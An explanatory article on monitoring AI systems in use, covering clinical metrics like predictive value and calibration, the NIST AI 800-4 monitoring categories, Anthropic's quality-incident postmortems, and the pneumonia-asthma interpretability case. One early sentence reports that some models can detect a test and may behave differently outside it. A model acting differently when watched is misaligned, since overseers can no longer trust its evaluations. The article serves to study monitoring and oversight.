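# Monitoring AI Systems in Use: Unforeseen Conditions and the Deterrence of Misuse

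## What does it mean to monitor an AI system in use?

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it repeatedly once it is in use, with a rule for what to do when a measurement falls out of range. The practice grew out of ordinary software, where engineers watched servers for crashes and slow responses long before today's AI systems existed. AI is harder to monitor because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so it can give bad answers even when the program runs normally and responds on time.

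AI systems differ in what they do. A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to what people type. An AI agent takes many steps with tools, such as running code or browsing, to reach a goal. The makers of each system build and test it for certain operating conditions, meaning particular inputs, users, surroundings and working practices. An unforeseen condition is a situation in use that the design and tests did not cover. Some arise unintentionally, as when a hospital starts using a new scanner. Others come from bad actors, people or groups who use or attack an AI system to do harm.

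### Why a test before release is not enough

Before release, the makers of an AI system test it on a sample of cases, such as questions or patient records, and count the right answers. The count is good evidence of how the system will perform on similar cases under similar conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call such tests valuable but limited, because most take place in controlled environments. They add that some models can detect a test, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently outside tests.

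A language model can give different answers even to the same question. It picks each word from candidates with different probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely candidate. Yet *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a prompt at this setting produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 9% for llama3.1-8b, a small Meta model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with how busy the service is.

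Different wording does no harm if the substance stays put, but often it doesn't. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) covers 26 small and medium models that took the same multiple-choice tests ten times over. Total scores hardly moved between repeats, while the small models answered only about 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. A steady total can hide a lot of flipping underneath, and what a user gets is one of the individual answers. (Larger models may well be steadier.)

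In medicine, the people using a system can create an even wider gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

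The transcripts give some idea why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Performance on exam questions did not predict these failures, and simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted them poorly. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old and the participants were acting out illnesses they did not have, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. The reason for the gap, that the exam tested the model without a person using it, probably still applies.

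### The basic measures

Suppose a clinic uses a model that analyzes photographs of the eye and flags patients who may have an eye disease caused by diabetes. In a trial, a specialist examines all 1,000 patients and gives each case a label, which is the true answer used to check the model's prediction.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
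| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 80 of 170, or 47%. So a flagged patient is slightly more likely not to have the disease than to have it, even though the model flags 80% of true cases.

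The share of correct answers is a poor guide here. The model classifies 890 patients correctly (89%), but a model that flagged nobody would score 90%.

Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the model is used in a town where 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it flags 8 true cases and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops to about 7%. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier (a model that sorts items into classes) that searches millions of chatbot requests for the few harmful ones.

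A model like this usually estimates a risk for each patient, and the clinic picks the cut-off above which the model flags a patient. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks patients, as the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher risk than a random healthy one. With 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, there are 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient has the higher risk in 81,000 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

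A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates. About 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, for example, should turn out to have the disease. A good AUC does not guarantee this. If every risk from a well-calibrated model were halved, the patients would be ranked in the same order and the AUC would remain 0.9, but 40% of the patients given a 20% risk would have the disease. A doctor who treats only patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more would leave them untreated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that calibration can worsen in this way while overall accuracy remains stable. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists the usual reasons, which are changes in the patients, in how common a disease is, in how staff take measurements and in how they work. It argues for treating calibration error over time as a main unit of clinical risk.

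### The monitoring loop

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. It describes a process that starts from a system's expected behaviour and can end in a correction. The process might run as follows in the eye clinic.

1. Choose a measure. The clinic settles on positive predictive value, because a specialist examines every flagged patient anyway and the labels cost nothing extra.
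2. Fix a baseline, the level of performance against which to compare later measurements. The trial gave 47%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which draws a similar loop as a flowchart, puts a check of the model before the start of monitoring. That is sensible, since a baseline from a model that is already failing would make failure look normal.
3. Collect data. Each month brings about 170 flags, with the specialist's verdict on each.
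4. Compare with a threshold. With so few flags, luck alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 4 percentage points, and a threshold of 46% would trip in about two months out of five. The clinic chooses 39%. A model that is as good as ever then trips it about one month in fifty.
5. Investigate. In the seventh month the model flags 240 patients and only 78 have the disease, which is 32.5%. Staff find that most of the extra flags come from a new camera that takes darker pictures.
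6. Repair, restrict or withdraw. The clinic can retrain the model on pictures from the new camera, accept pictures only from the old one, or switch the model off and send everybody to the specialist. Then the loop starts again, with a fresh baseline if the model has changed.

The clinic needs to investigate before retraining the model, because positive predictive value would also have dropped if the model were as good as before but the clinic had begun to see healthier patients. If 50 patients in 1,000 were ill instead of 100, positive predictive value would be 30%, and retraining would not help.

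A monitor may also raise no alarm when the model's performance gets worse. Suppose the model began to flag half as many people in both groups, 40 of the ill and 45 of the healthy. Positive predictive value would stay at 47%, but the number of ill patients it missed would triple, from 20 to 60. To notice that, the clinic would have to examine a sample of the patients the model did not flag.

Withdrawing an AI system from use takes preparation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that NIST is now revising, calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use. A clinic that has let its specialists go, for example, has no one to take over the system's work when monitoring reveals a problem.

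It is hard to say how well such loops work in practice. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of them evaluated it in live production, and 45 had no formal evaluation. Tools have largely automated observing and detecting, but setting up the monitor, investigating and responding still take a good deal of human work.

### Accuracy, reliability and protection

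Monitoring can serve three aims: accuracy (the answers are right), reliability (the system keeps working, including outside normal conditions), and protection (the system withstands attack and misuse). In the eye clinic, the specialist's verdicts help show whether the model is accurate. The model is reliable if it returns a usable reading for every photograph, including those from a new camera. Protection includes preventing anyone from extracting patient records from the system or altering a photograph to get a clean result.

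NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes slightly finer distinctions. It defines reliability as performance without failure for a given time "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses. The broad sense of reliability covers both. It also distinguishes resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, from security, which includes resilience as well as the means to avoid and fend off attacks.

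A system can do well on one aim and badly on another. Perhaps the most awkward case for an operator is a service that is always available but increasingly wrong, because the usual software metrics (uptime, speed, error counts) all look normal. This has happened at least twice to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Users had been complaining since early August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent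 issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, but it had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three separate changes in March and April. One was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code review and several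 kinds of test. Another change told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Users again noticed first. Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three changes by 20 April.

Both accounts come from Anthropic itself, though they are not especially flattering. The weak point in each case seems to have been the comparison with a baseline. Anthropic was receiving complaints but had no settled way to tell whether the number was unusual.

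Protection is also distinct from accuracy, but for a different reason. When someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, a correct answer is a failure, and a more accurate model fails worse. A model that refused every request would be very hard to misuse, but it would also be useless. And an operator can infer little from good accuracy on ordinary inputs about how a model will handle inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it, which NIST counts among the common security concerns.

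### The categories in NIST AI 800-4

The report by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, tries to give this scattered field a common vocabulary. The team began with 23 papers and developed a set of categories from their own draft and from proposals that three language models made based on the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. The report gives the total as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. Citations and suggestions from attendees brought the reading list to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report describes what practitioners and researchers talk about, but the team did not test any monitoring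 method.

They give monitoring three purposes. The first is to validate that a system operates reliably and as expected in the real world. The second is to track unforeseen outputs, which may come from run-to-run variation, changing inputs or distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The third is to identify unexpected consequences of putting AI into new or changing contexts. A loop with a measure and a threshold works well for validation but less well for finding surprises, because somebody has to think of a measure before anyone can track it. The eye clinic's monthly figure would never show that nurses had stopped looking at the photographs themselves. To discover that, an operator needs more open-ended methods, such as field studies and incident reports, both of which Rao and colleagues count as monitoring.

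Their six categories fit the three aims only loosely:

| Category | Question in the NIST report | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Accuracy and reliability |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Reliability |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Accuracy, as users experience it |
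| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Protection |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Any of the three, depending on the rule |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | None; it concerns effects on society |

The Anthropic incidents belong under functionality, and an operational monitor would have missed them. The medical study by Bean and colleagues belongs under human factors, because all three models would have passed a functionality check of their ability to name medical conditions. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the papers, and the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues take the greater attention to human factors at the workshops, and the many obstacles attendees raised, as a sign that researchers may have neglected the subject.

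## What did the 2015 pneumonia study find?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that would easily have passed a functionality check but might still have led to patients' deaths. The models estimated how likely a person with pneumonia was to die, and they ranked patients well. But they had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. The work began in Pittsburgh about twenty years before the paper.

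### The Pittsburgh project

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to make pneumonia cheaper to treat. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home. The team hoped a model could identify low-risk patients when they arrived, so that doctors could send them home with antibiotics.

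The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia between July 1987 and December 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 features to describe each patient, from age and a history of asthma to blood tests and chest X-rays. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight kinds of model using data from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

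Every patient in the data had been in hospital, although the purpose was to decide who could be treated at home. The 1997 paper explicitly assumes that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home, and the asthma problem comes from that assumption.

All eight models did well on the test. When a model declared about 30% of the patients safe, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died, whichever model it was. The differences between models were so small that, by Cooper and colleagues' own estimate, a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons over two million, to tell logistic regression reliably from the others. (Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results.)

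Caruana was a member of the project, and the 2015 paper calls neural networks its most accurate models. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the training data. The paper reports that on one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

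Those figures match the 2005 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which used a second group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and intensive care as well as death. The gap between the networks and logistic regression in that paper was probably smaller than it looks. Logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. A set of readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the best network's 0.863. On the original 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02. So the networks were ahead, but the team could do without them and lose fairly little predictive performance.

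### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods learned rules that a person could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5, predict low risk. One program generated many such rules, and a second picked a subset that worked well together.

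The team's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die, so the researchers set the second program to count a death in the low-risk group as 30 times as bad as a false warning about a patient who survived. The resulting rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. These rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly. Rules that counted both mistakes equally classified 90% correctly, but they put nearly everybody in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 patients who died.

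The rule about asthma comes from later accounts by Caruana, who worked on the project, and does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 papers. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), the summary of a talk, he recalls that one night the system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting.

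The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early. Hospitals treat them as high-risk patients and probably admit them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. On this account, the treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 features recorded whether a patient went to intensive care, so a model trained on those features could not directly separate the effect of asthma from that of the care.

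The rule is therefore correct about patients who get that care, but dangerous as a reason to withhold it. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under the usual treatment should keep the asthma pattern in its model because it improves the forecast. But a hospital that uses the same model to decide whom to admit might send home the people who most need to stay.

### Why the neural networks stayed out of the trial

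The project planned a clinical trial of machine learning for admission decisions, and the neural networks were strong candidates. The team reasoned that the networks had certainly learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner, since they had trained on the same data. Nobody confirmed this by inspecting a network. The one in the 1997 evaluation had roughly 600 weights, and no single weight represented "asthma lowers risk".

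The researchers could have fixed just the asthma problem by retraining the network without asthma patients or without the asthma feature. They could also have relabelled every asthma patient in the training data as a death. The model would then have rated asthma as high-risk, but the labels would have treated needing care as the same as dying.

The team worried about what else the networks had learned. The networks were more accurate than the rules, so they might well have picked up patterns that the rules had missed. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The team had no way to list such patterns, so it decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had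 also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single negative number, which someone could change to zero or a positive number.

The project continued some work on neural networks. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, estimated that using a network for admission decisions in US emergency departments might save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. They called the analysis preliminary and said that only an experiment could settle the question. In their test the network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, 132 of whom had been in hospital. The estimate assumes that those 132 would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is more believable for patients with a very low predicted risk. That is generally reasonable, but a model also predicts a low risk for patients whose condition usually gets them excellent care.

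### How a GA2M works

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of intelligible model, meaning a model whose learned rules a person can read directly. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, and it has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each xⱼ is one feature, such as age, and each fⱼ is a graph that gives a score for every value of that feature. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that gives a score for every combination of values of two features. The number β₀ is a baseline that applies to every patient.

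The model calculates a patient's risk by adding one score from each graph to the baseline, then converting the total, s, to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of −2.197 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no pairs. A straight line fits some features badly, such as body temperature, where risk in these data is somewhat higher below 36°C and rises steeply above about 40°C. In the 1990s, doctors worked around this by dividing each measurement into ranges by hand.

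The paper and the slides from Caruana's later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the fitting roughly as follows.

1. Fit the single-feature graphs. The program builds many small decision trees, each using one feature, and takes the features in turn. Each new tree corrects part of the error that the earlier trees have left.
2. Freeze these graphs and calculate the residuals, the differences between the predictions and what happened.
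3. Rank every pair of features by how well it accounts for the residuals. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs.
4. Add the best pairs and fit their heat maps in the same way. Trials on held-back parts of the training data led to ten pairs for pneumonia, so the model had 56 terms in all.

The researchers trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, a method called bagging. Averaging makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, and the spread between the 100 versions gives rough error bars for each graph. The researchers also shifted each graph so that its average score across the training patients was zero. A positive score then means that a feature raises the patient's risk above the average, and a negative score means that the feature lowers the risk.

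### Accuracy on two datasets

Of the 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 died, or 10.86%. The researchers kept the division into training and test patients from the 1990s. They also trained models on a second, much larger dataset, in which the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving it. The AUCs on the test patients were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
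|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM (single-feature graphs only) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees, which makes them accurate but hard to interpret. The GA2M performed best on pneumonia and matched LogitBoost on readmission.

On pneumonia, the GA2M's AUC is only about 0.014 higher than logistic regression's, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Its table also has no row for a neural network. If the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, they would have scored about 0.86, much the same as the GA2M.

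Most of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of the graphs. When the researchers gave the GA2M the doctors' hand-made ranges instead of the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The paper's argument would have held even with a tie, though. The team in the 1990s had given up some accuracy to get a model it could read, and these results suggest that it would not have to now, at least with data that fit in a table.

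### What the graphs revealed

The model's graph for asthma again showed a lower risk score for patients with asthma than for those without. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death, two similar patterns that the project had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it, and they recommend further investigation before anyone uses the model. Caruana's later talks add heart disease and an obstructed airway. In his 2017 summary, he says that the rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team's worry about unknown patterns in the neural networks was probably justified.

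Some graphs instead revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate graph showed high risk at very low and very high rates, but nothing of interest between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a zero. A hospital that entered a normal pulse of 80 would therefore be giving the model a number absent from its training data. An AUC from the same database could not reveal this problem, because the test patients had the same zeros.

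The age graph is flat until 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. It falls after 100, which the researchers attribute to having very few patients that old. They suggest that retirement may explain the jump at 67, since it can change a person's activity, insurance and readiness to see a doctor. The jump at 86 might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an artifact of how the model was fitted.

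### Removing or redrawing a term

A GA2M only adds up scores, so a person can change one graph and leave the others as they are. They can remove a graph by setting its score to zero for every patient. This does not raise or lower predictions overall, because each graph's scores average zero across the training patients. They can also redraw a graph by replacing the learned scores with ones based on medical knowledge, such as a positive score for asthma.

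Suppose a patient has asthma and is average in every other way, so that the rest of the model gives a total of −2.197. The hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. (The scores and the cut-off are invented. The doctor who set the range for the 2005 analysis thought that cut-offs between 1% and 5% were relevant.)

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
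| −0.3, as learned | −2.497 | 7.6% | Home |
| 0, removed | −2.197 | 10.0% | On the cut-off |
| +0.3, redrawn | −1.897 | 13.0% | Hospital |

The edit changes the decision, but no one can estimate the +0.3 from the data, which contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home. A doctor has to judge how dangerous untreated pneumonia is for someone with asthma, and that judgment then becomes part of the model's precise-looking percentage.

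Editing the asthma graph may also fix only part of the problem. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate features in these data, and a patient with asthma may well have one or both. If the graphs for those features reflect some of the same extra care, they will still lower the predicted risk.

This is probably also why Caruana advises against deleting suspect features before training. Without an asthma feature, the model could attribute part of the asthma effect to related features, where a reader would be less likely to recognize it. He recommends training the model with all the features, checking what it has learned, and then editing it. This method relies on a reader noticing that a graph is wrong, and later experiments have tested whether readers do.

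### Why a held-out test cannot expose the fault

Machine-learning researchers usually check a model with a held-out test, which uses cases they kept out of training. This test reveals when a model has memorized its training data. It could not reveal the asthma fault, because the researchers had randomly divided one group of hospital patients into training and test sets. The patients with asthma in the test set had received the same fast, intensive care as those in the training set and survived at the same high rate.

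For 1,000 test patients like the one in the example, the unedited model predicts a death rate of 7.6%. If 76 of them died, the model would be perfectly calibrated for patients with asthma. Perhaps 200 would have died if the hospital had sent them all home, but the test data don't include that outcome. The repaired model predicts 130 deaths, so it looks worse on the test even though it is safer, and anyone who chose between the two on test performance would choose the dangerous one.

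The hospital needs to know how patients would do under a different decision, and it can learn this only from patients for whom somebody made that decision. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They suggested randomizing the doctors instead, so that some would see the model's advice and others would not, and comparing how the two groups of patients did.

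Monitoring after release would have a better chance of catching the error than the held-out test, because patients with asthma would start going home. But it would have to include those patients, and a hospital that tracked deaths only on its wards would miss anyone who died at home. Monitoring is also harder when treatment changes in response to a model.

### Explaining single predictions

A person can look through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the readmission data were a harder case, with 3,956 features for each patient, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. The researchers trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 patients from 2013. The aim was to identify the roughly 9% of the 2013 patients who would be readmitted within 30 days. Testing on a later year is closer to real use than dividing one group at random,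 although the way a hospital treats patients may not change much from one year to the next.

The GA2M for this task had over 4,000 terms, too many to read one by one. Caruana and colleagues therefore explained the predictions for three individual patients by listing the terms that added most to each patient's risk.

The first patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 of them in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The next terms were large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure and chest pain. The researchers infer from these drugs that the patient had a stubborn infection and probably heart disease.

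The second patient's risk was about as high, but for different reasons. All six top terms were drugs, including two chemotherapy drugs, two steroids and a treatment for nausea, which suggests aggressive treatment of a cancer that was not responding well. Together the six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. The paper incorrectly gives this factor as three.

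The third patient had a risk of 8.7%, close to the average, and no single term added more than 0.07.

These lists are useful but less complete than they look. The first patient's log-odds have to rise by nearly 5 points to get from the average risk to 93%. The six terms shown add about 1.5, so most of the increase comes from terms that are not on the list. The researchers acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction, and say that typically fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. A list of a hundred terms would be accurate, but probably too long for a doctor to read during a ward round.

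The explanation also shows only how the model calculated its prediction. The model has learned that high doses of certain drugs are associated with readmission, but a person has to infer from the drugs that the patient has cancer. Someone who read the listed factors as causes might conclude that withholding chemotherapy would keep the patient out of hospital.

### Limits of the evidence

Caruana and colleagues warn against causal readings of this kind. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the graphs of related features, even though the patients were the same. They say that a detail such as the jump in risk after 65 could reflect overfitting, a link with another variable (measured or not), or a real effect, and that they cannot yet tell which.

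The warning also applies to the asthma story. The paper states as fact that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, whereas in Caruana's 2017 account the doctors say that they "probably" did. Neither gives figures for how often it happened, and the study did not test the explanation.

At least one other explanation is plausible. If doctors admit people with asthma as a precaution, including some with fairly mild pneumonia, the patients with asthma in a hospital database will be less ill on average than the others. They would die less often even if the hospital did nothing special for them. The model's other 45 features correct for some of this difference, but perhaps not all. The asthma graph is a poor guide to admission under either explanation, but sending these patients home could have been disastrous if care was saving them, and less so if many had mild cases. Researchers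 would need to know how ill each patient was on arrival and what treatment followed to distinguish between the explanations. Without that information, the study also cannot show whether asthma itself makes pneumonia more or less deadly.

The study also used only old records and did not follow a model in use, so it gives no direct evidence about how well monitoring works. It does show why monitoring cannot simply repeat the pre-release test on more data of the same kind.

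The team kept the neural network away from patients. People sometimes say, wrongly, that a hospital used it and that patients with asthma died as a result. Caruana's slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017) count it as good luck that nobody deployed the network in 1995. The harm was hypothetical, and the evidence that the network had learned the asthma pattern at all was indirect.

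The same research also gave doctors a simpler tool. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts patients into five classes. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of a model of this general kind, which is the sort of experiment that the asthma problem calls for. In that trial, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming the patients' well-being.

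## Can experts find a model's hidden faults by reading it?

Experts can find a model's faults by reading it only if the faults are visible in its graphs, the experts notice them, and they can tell dangerous patterns from quirks of the fitting method. The evidence is good for the first condition and much weaker for the other two. People usually draw a simpler lesson from the pneumonia study, that experts who can read a model can catch its dangerous patterns before anyone gets hurt. Caruana draws this lesson too, and told the North Carolina Medical Journal that a model doctors can understand "puts the human expert back in the loop."

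### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Later intelligible models revealed more patterns like the asthma rule. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models to 24,508 intensive-care records. The risk of death should rise with blood pressure above the normal range, but the graph of risk dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively once their blood pressure passes one of these round numbers, so patients just above it do better than those just below.

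Another graph, for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, dropped sharply at exactly 332. Staff rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) use such patterns to criticize medicine itself in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. Guidelines tend to use round numbers because they are easy to remember and apply. For example, two standard intensive-care scores use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

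Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 8% at a creatinine level of 2.5 to 12% at 3.5, and that the risk with treatment is 9% at any level. Treatment then lowers the risk for patients above 2.75. A hospital that starts treatment at 3.5 exposes everyone between 2.75 and 3.5 to extra risk, up to 3 percentage points just below the cut-off. A model trained on the hospital's records would show risk climbing to 12% and then falling to 9% at 3.5.

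As with asthma, that fall would mislead anyone who used the model to decide who needs care, but it suggests to someone studying the hospital that treatment should start earlier.

### Editing a model by hand

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues present GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors redraw a model's graphs on screen. They tried it on the pneumonia data, setting the effect of asthma to zero and raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. In the sample they used for checking, it affected 28 patients and produced two new false alarms.

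They also edited a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children, and the model had an AUC of 0.865. A physician on the team removed a peak in risk at 96°F, which had no physiological explanation. The physician also filled in a dip between 103 and 104°F, which might have come from doctors delaying treatment while they waited to see whether a fever drug worked. The physician feared that a child could die because a reading fell into such a dip.

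Some of the edits depended on values as well as medical facts. The physician left the model's predicted risk high for blood pressure readings that were probably errors, because a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

Different people may also edit the same graph differently. Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment and found that the model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one of them to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert.

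These trials show that experts can find and change suspicious patterns, but not how many they miss, since nobody had a full list of the models' faults. The team also had an advantage with pneumonia, because one member, Caruana, had known about the asthma rule since the 1990s. The paper came out before any hospital had used the edited sepsis model, so it has no evidence on whether the edits helped patients.

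### Equally accurate models that disagree

Experts who read different models may reach different conclusions. Chang and colleagues compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. The four best methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gives little reason to choose among them, but the graphs of their models often differed.

The task in one dataset was to predict which of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. A method that draws on all the features learned a clear effect of race, while a variant that relies mainly on the strongest features learned almost none. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.743 and 0.745. Someone who read only the second model might conclude that race played no part in its predictions, but the effect could have moved into other features correlated with race.

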